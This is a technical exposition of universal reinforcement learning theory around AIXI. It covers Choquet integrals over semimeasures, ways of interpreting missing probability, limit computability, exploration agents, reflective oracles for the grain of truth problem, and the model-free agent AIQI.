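The core of ν is the set of all probability distributions over infinite histories that give every event at least the probability that ν gives it. Roughly, these distributions differ in how the probability missing after each history is divided among its continuations. A cautious agent can then judge a policy by its lowest expected total reward under any distribution in the core.

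The Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, gives this minimum directly. If f is the discounted total and is never negative, the integral is

∫_0^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

For each level b, ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the total is guaranteed to reach b. An interrupted history counts towards this probability only if every possible continuation would reach b.

Consider again Wyeth and Hutter's example with a safe action 1, which pays 1, and an action 2, which pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose that 0 is also a possible reward, even though the environment never pays it. The first reward from action 2 contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the total, the second 0.5, the third 0.25. For a policy that always takes action 2:

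| Level b of the total | Rewards that must arrive | Probability | Contribution to the integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.03125 |

The contributions add up to 2/3, which is the recursive value. Always taking action 1 has value 1 under both definitions, since no probability is missing.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the two definitions agree whenever the set of possible rewards is finite and contains 0 and no negative numbers. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, so, like an ending, it adds nothing to the total.

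In their original example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and they note that the Choquet integral is then higher than 2/3. The worst continuation now gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the total is certain to reach 1. It reaches the levels from 1 to 1.5 with probability 1/2, those from 1.5 to 1.75 with probability 1/4, and so on, so the integral is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3. This is large enough to reverse the cautious agent's preference, so it prefers action 2, while an agent with the recursive value prefers action 1.

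| Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2, recursive | Always action 2, Choquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 (1 subtracted from each) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2, −1 (3 subtracted from each) | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

In the last three rows, the Choquet integral favours action 2 by exactly 1/3. Adding a constant to every possible reward adds the same constant to the integral for every policy, so it never changes the agent's choice, whereas under the recursive value it can.

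### When estimates of the value can only rise

Wyeth and Hutter also showed that the optimal Choquet value at the start is lower semicomputable if the environment is lower semicomputable and the utility of an infinite history is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable. For discounted reward with 0 among the possible rewards, this value is the numerator from the earlier proof, whose estimates only rise. It needs no division because the agent has not observed anything yet. Once percepts have arrived, the agent has to divide by the uncertain probability of its history, so the estimates can go down as well as up.

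With negative rewards, the recursive value may not be lower semicomputable even at the start. Suppose the first percept has a reward of −1 and arrives only if a certain program stops. The value is 0 if the program runs forever and negative if it stops. If we could approximate the value from below, the estimates would eventually exceed a suitable negative number exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can confirm that for every program. The Choquet integral does not have this problem if rewards are bounded and the total discount weight is computable, because we can shift the rewards until none is negative, approximate the integral from below, and then subtract the shift.

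Lower semicomputable values do not make the best action easier to find, though. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 0.3 and 0.2 after a million steps of computing. They may later rise to 0.5 and 0.6, or they may never change again. Comparing two numbers that we can approximate only from below is already a Σ_2 problem, so the policies stay at the same levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Wyeth and Hutter mention that, depending on the strength of the proof system, lower semicomputability can help to show the convergence of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a given length and running time.

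### Death, ignorance or rescaling

The death interpretation has the simpler mathematics. Wyeth and Hutter proved that every semimeasure with total probability one corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The probability of a finite history is the amount of probability the semimeasure loses at that point. The agent can then maximise ordinary expected utility, and a designer can assign a separate utility to each way of ending. For example, a designer who wants a robot to deliver a parcel within 1,000 steps and then shut down can give a high utility to histories that end right after the delivery. A worst-case rule can't express this, because it values an interrupted history by its worst continuation.

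But this freedom helps only if missing probability is related to shutting down. The programs in AIXI's mixture lose probability when they get stuck, and a program can get stuck while the robot keeps running. The designer also has to choose a utility for endings. Whether a utility of zero for all later rewards counts as good or bad depends on the other rewards, as the shifted rewards showed, so zero is not a neutral choice.

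On the ignorance interpretation, the mixture is a practical way to pool predictions, and none of its programs has to be true. A program that stops printing makes no further predictions. This interpretation describes the missing probability better if the real environment never ends, and shifting the rewards doesn't change the resulting preferences. But the preferences depend on another convention, the list of possible rewards. In the example, adding 0 to that list changed the preferred action, although the environment never gives a reward of 0.

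Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism either. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the core allows any value from 2/3 to 2 for always taking action 2, depending on what follows an interruption, while always taking action 1 is worth exactly 1. Two equally ignorant agents would therefore act differently if one were optimistic and took action 2 while the other were pessimistic and took action 1.

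A designer could also rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, as in Solomonoff's normalisation. In the example, action 2 would then be certain to bring its rewards, and always taking it would be worth 2. This method uses the predictions of the programs that are still running, which seems more sensible than assuming the worst. But the agent then ignores every warning that an action is fatal, including correct ones. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

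All three approaches have ε-optimal agents that are limit computable. This holds because a machine with a halting oracle can compute the rescaled probabilities and the worst-case values for discounted reward, and it can ignore the distant future in both cases. Limit computability is therefore not a reason to prefer one approach over another.

### Adding exploration

An ε-optimal AIXI may still explore too little, because it is optimal only according to its own beliefs. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, normally acts like AIXI. But if some policy is expected to yield more information than a threshold ε_t, BayesExp explores by following that policy for a whole effective horizon. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the agent ages.

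In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter gave a limit computable agent of this kind that is weakly asymptotically optimal. The guarantee requires the ε_t-effective horizon divided by t·ε_t to tend to zero. Geometric weights satisfy this if the threshold ε_t falls slowly enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/ln t, the horizon at step one million is about 25 steps and the ratio is about 0.0003. Quadratic weights fail for every threshold because the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. This fits the earlier result that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with quadratic weights.

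### Agents that can predict one another

Limit computability matters more when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI's mixture contains no environment with a second AIXI in it, so AIXI's usual guarantees don't cover such an environment. The general problem, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem, is to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

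Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some step t or the first defection, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best response to any such belief has the same form. The class no longer contains its own best responses if we add the strategy "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move".

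In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) found a class that contains every computable strategy. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program prints 1 with probability above p. The program may flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when the probability is exactly p, which avoids a paradox when a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0 and then prints the less likely digit. For this program, the oracle must give each answer half of the time.

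If a program may never print anything, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either 1 or 0. Every semimeasure in the class then becomes a probability measure, and the iterative and recursive values are equal. This freedom also keeps the oracle weak. For example, a program might print 1 if a second program halts and print nothing otherwise. If the second program halts, the oracle must answer that the probability of 1 is above 1/2. If it never halts, the oracle may give the same answer, so that answer doesn't show whether the second program halts.

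Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable:

1. List all possible queries. At stage k, consider only the first k, and round the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k). There are finitely many such partial oracles.
2. Run the programs in these queries for k steps, and discard every partial oracle whose answers contradict the results.
3. Try to extend a surviving partial oracle to stage k + 1, then to stage k + 2 and so on. If no extension survives, go back and try another.

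A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives partial oracles that the search does not rule out at any stage. The search therefore abandons each dead end after finitely many steps, and its answer to each query converges.

The oracle also solves the problem of ties. To compare two actions, an agent can write a program that prints 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference in their values, and ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. The class therefore contains policies that are exactly Bayes-optimal, not just ε-optimal, although they sometimes have to choose at random. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for AIXI, because the mixture here is different. Its conditional probabilities are computable with the oracle, and the oracle has filled in the missing probability.

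Even with a grain of truth, Bayes-optimal players may never learn to act well in an unknown game, because they avoid actions they believe are dangerous. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, which explores enough for the players to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that their 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned Bayes-optimal players in a known repeated game. It supplies that solution and also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

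### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by having the agent predict its own actions together with its percepts, as parts of one universe. One version uses reflective oracles and can plan over an infinite horizon, but the oracle assigns missing probability arbitrarily, which affects the agent's predictions in ways unrelated to simplicity.

The second version uses a new oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture itself and leaves out the missing probability. All agents must then share one prior. They can also make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

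The paper proves that this oracle exists, but existence alone does not give an upper bound on its level. For some priors, the oracle is strong enough to solve the halting problem. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.8 to a machine that copies the rest of the mixture until the output reads 1^n 0, and then prints 0 if program n stops and nothing otherwise. After 1^n 0, the mixture gives the next symbol being 0 a probability of at least 0.8 if program n stops and at most 0.2 if it doesn't, so one query determines whether program n stops. No limit computable reflective oracle can do this, but the paper's oracle might still be limit computable, as the halting problem is.

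In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability τ, it acts at random instead. The actual discounted total is known only H steps later, so AIQI divides its history into interleaved series, each recording a total once every N steps.

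Kim and Lee proved that if AIQI's predictors have a grain of truth, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI meets their conditions with H = 66, N = 104, predictions rounded down to multiples of 0.001, and a random action once every 1,000 steps on average. A reflective oracle can supply the grain of truth if AIQI breaks ties at random. If that oracle is limit computable, so is AIQI.

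The drawback of having no model is that AIQI learns only from its own behaviour. Suppose it watches a demonstrator who often starts a task with a large reward but rarely finishes it. AIQI learns that starting the task usually yields little reward, and keeps avoiding the task when it takes over, although it could finish it every time. AIXI would learn the rules of the task from the same history and do well.

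| Agent | Level | Discounting | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive value | limit computable | summable, lower semicomputable | 0 to 1 |
| BayesExp, approximate version | limit computable | horizon short compared with the agent's age | 0 to 1 |
| Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle | limit computable | summable | 0 to 1 |
| Self-predicting agent with a reflective oracle | limit computable if the oracle is | geometric | finite set from 0 to 1 |
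| Self-predicting agent with the new oracle | can be as hard as the halting problem | geometric | finite set from 0 to 1 |
| AIQI with a reflective oracle | limit computable if the oracle is | geometric or faster | finite set from 0 to 1 |

BayesExp and AIQI need stricter conditions on discounting for their learning guarantees. A designer who chooses quadratic weights can still approximate AIXI in the limit, but loses both guarantees. BayesExp explores for a whole horizon at a time, which would take up too much of its time. AIQI needs a fixed number of steps H that covers the effective horizon at every time step, but with quadratic weights the horizon grows without limit. Thompson sampling keeps its weaker guarantee about the expected shortfall.
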